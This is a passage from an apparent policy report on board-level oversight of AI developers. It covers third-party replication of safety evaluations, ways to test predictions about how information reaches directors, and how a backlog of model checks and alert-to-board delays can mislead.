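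Having an outsider repeat a developer's tests works only if the outsider has the same version of the model, the same tools, and as much skill at drawing out the model's full capabilities. Repeating a test also can't reveal a danger that nobody tested for. Few developers have provided for outside replication. On allowing third parties to replicate evaluations, Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score, 50%, to Anthropic and 25% to OpenAI, and noted that both companies reserved the right to decide whether to allow it.

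### Facts that would test the predictions

Disasters are too rare to provide a useful test of these predictions, so tests have to use facts about how information moves. Most of these facts are already in company records, and a committee such as the SSC could collect them without publishing anything sensitive.

| Prediction | Fact to collect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tougher boards without their own access hear less | Incidents that management reports unprompted, before and after a more critical director joins | Reports stay level or rise although directors gain no new access |
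| Independent directors add little where models are secret | Decisions that directors changed, for internal models and for releases | They change internal testing as often as releases |
| Directors rarely see delay as an option | Share of release papers that include a delay, with its costs and benefits | Most papers include one |
| Warnings stop below the top | Days between a staff alert and notice to the board, and the number of alerts that never arrived | Most alerts about events on a written list arrive within days |
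| Relevant, independent expertise helps, but may raise appetite for risk | Which directors asked for extra tests, what the tests found, and how each director voted | Directors without recent experience ask for equally useful tests, and experts are no readier to approve |
| A second channel helps if it fails for different reasons | Incidents that reached the board through only one channel, and who set each channel's scope | Channels that management limits still reveal what managers left out |

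Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish a named person behind each important decision, a date, a number that someone else can check, and evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, because a good challenge can make a stop unnecessary.

They would also have companies publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check one. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 110 days, roughly the interval between major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, and a thorough check takes 150 days. If one team checks the models in order, the results for the first arrive 150 days after it is ready, and the results for the third arrive 230 days after it is ready. Directors who saw only the individual reports could believe the company checks everything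 and not notice that the delay grows with each model.

The average time between an alert and notice to the board can also mislead, because it leaves out alerts that never reach directors. A company that passed on only the most obvious emergencies would have an excellent average. To interpret the average, directors would also need a count of the alerts that staff closed without telling them, and a sample of those alerts chosen by someone outside the teams that closed them.
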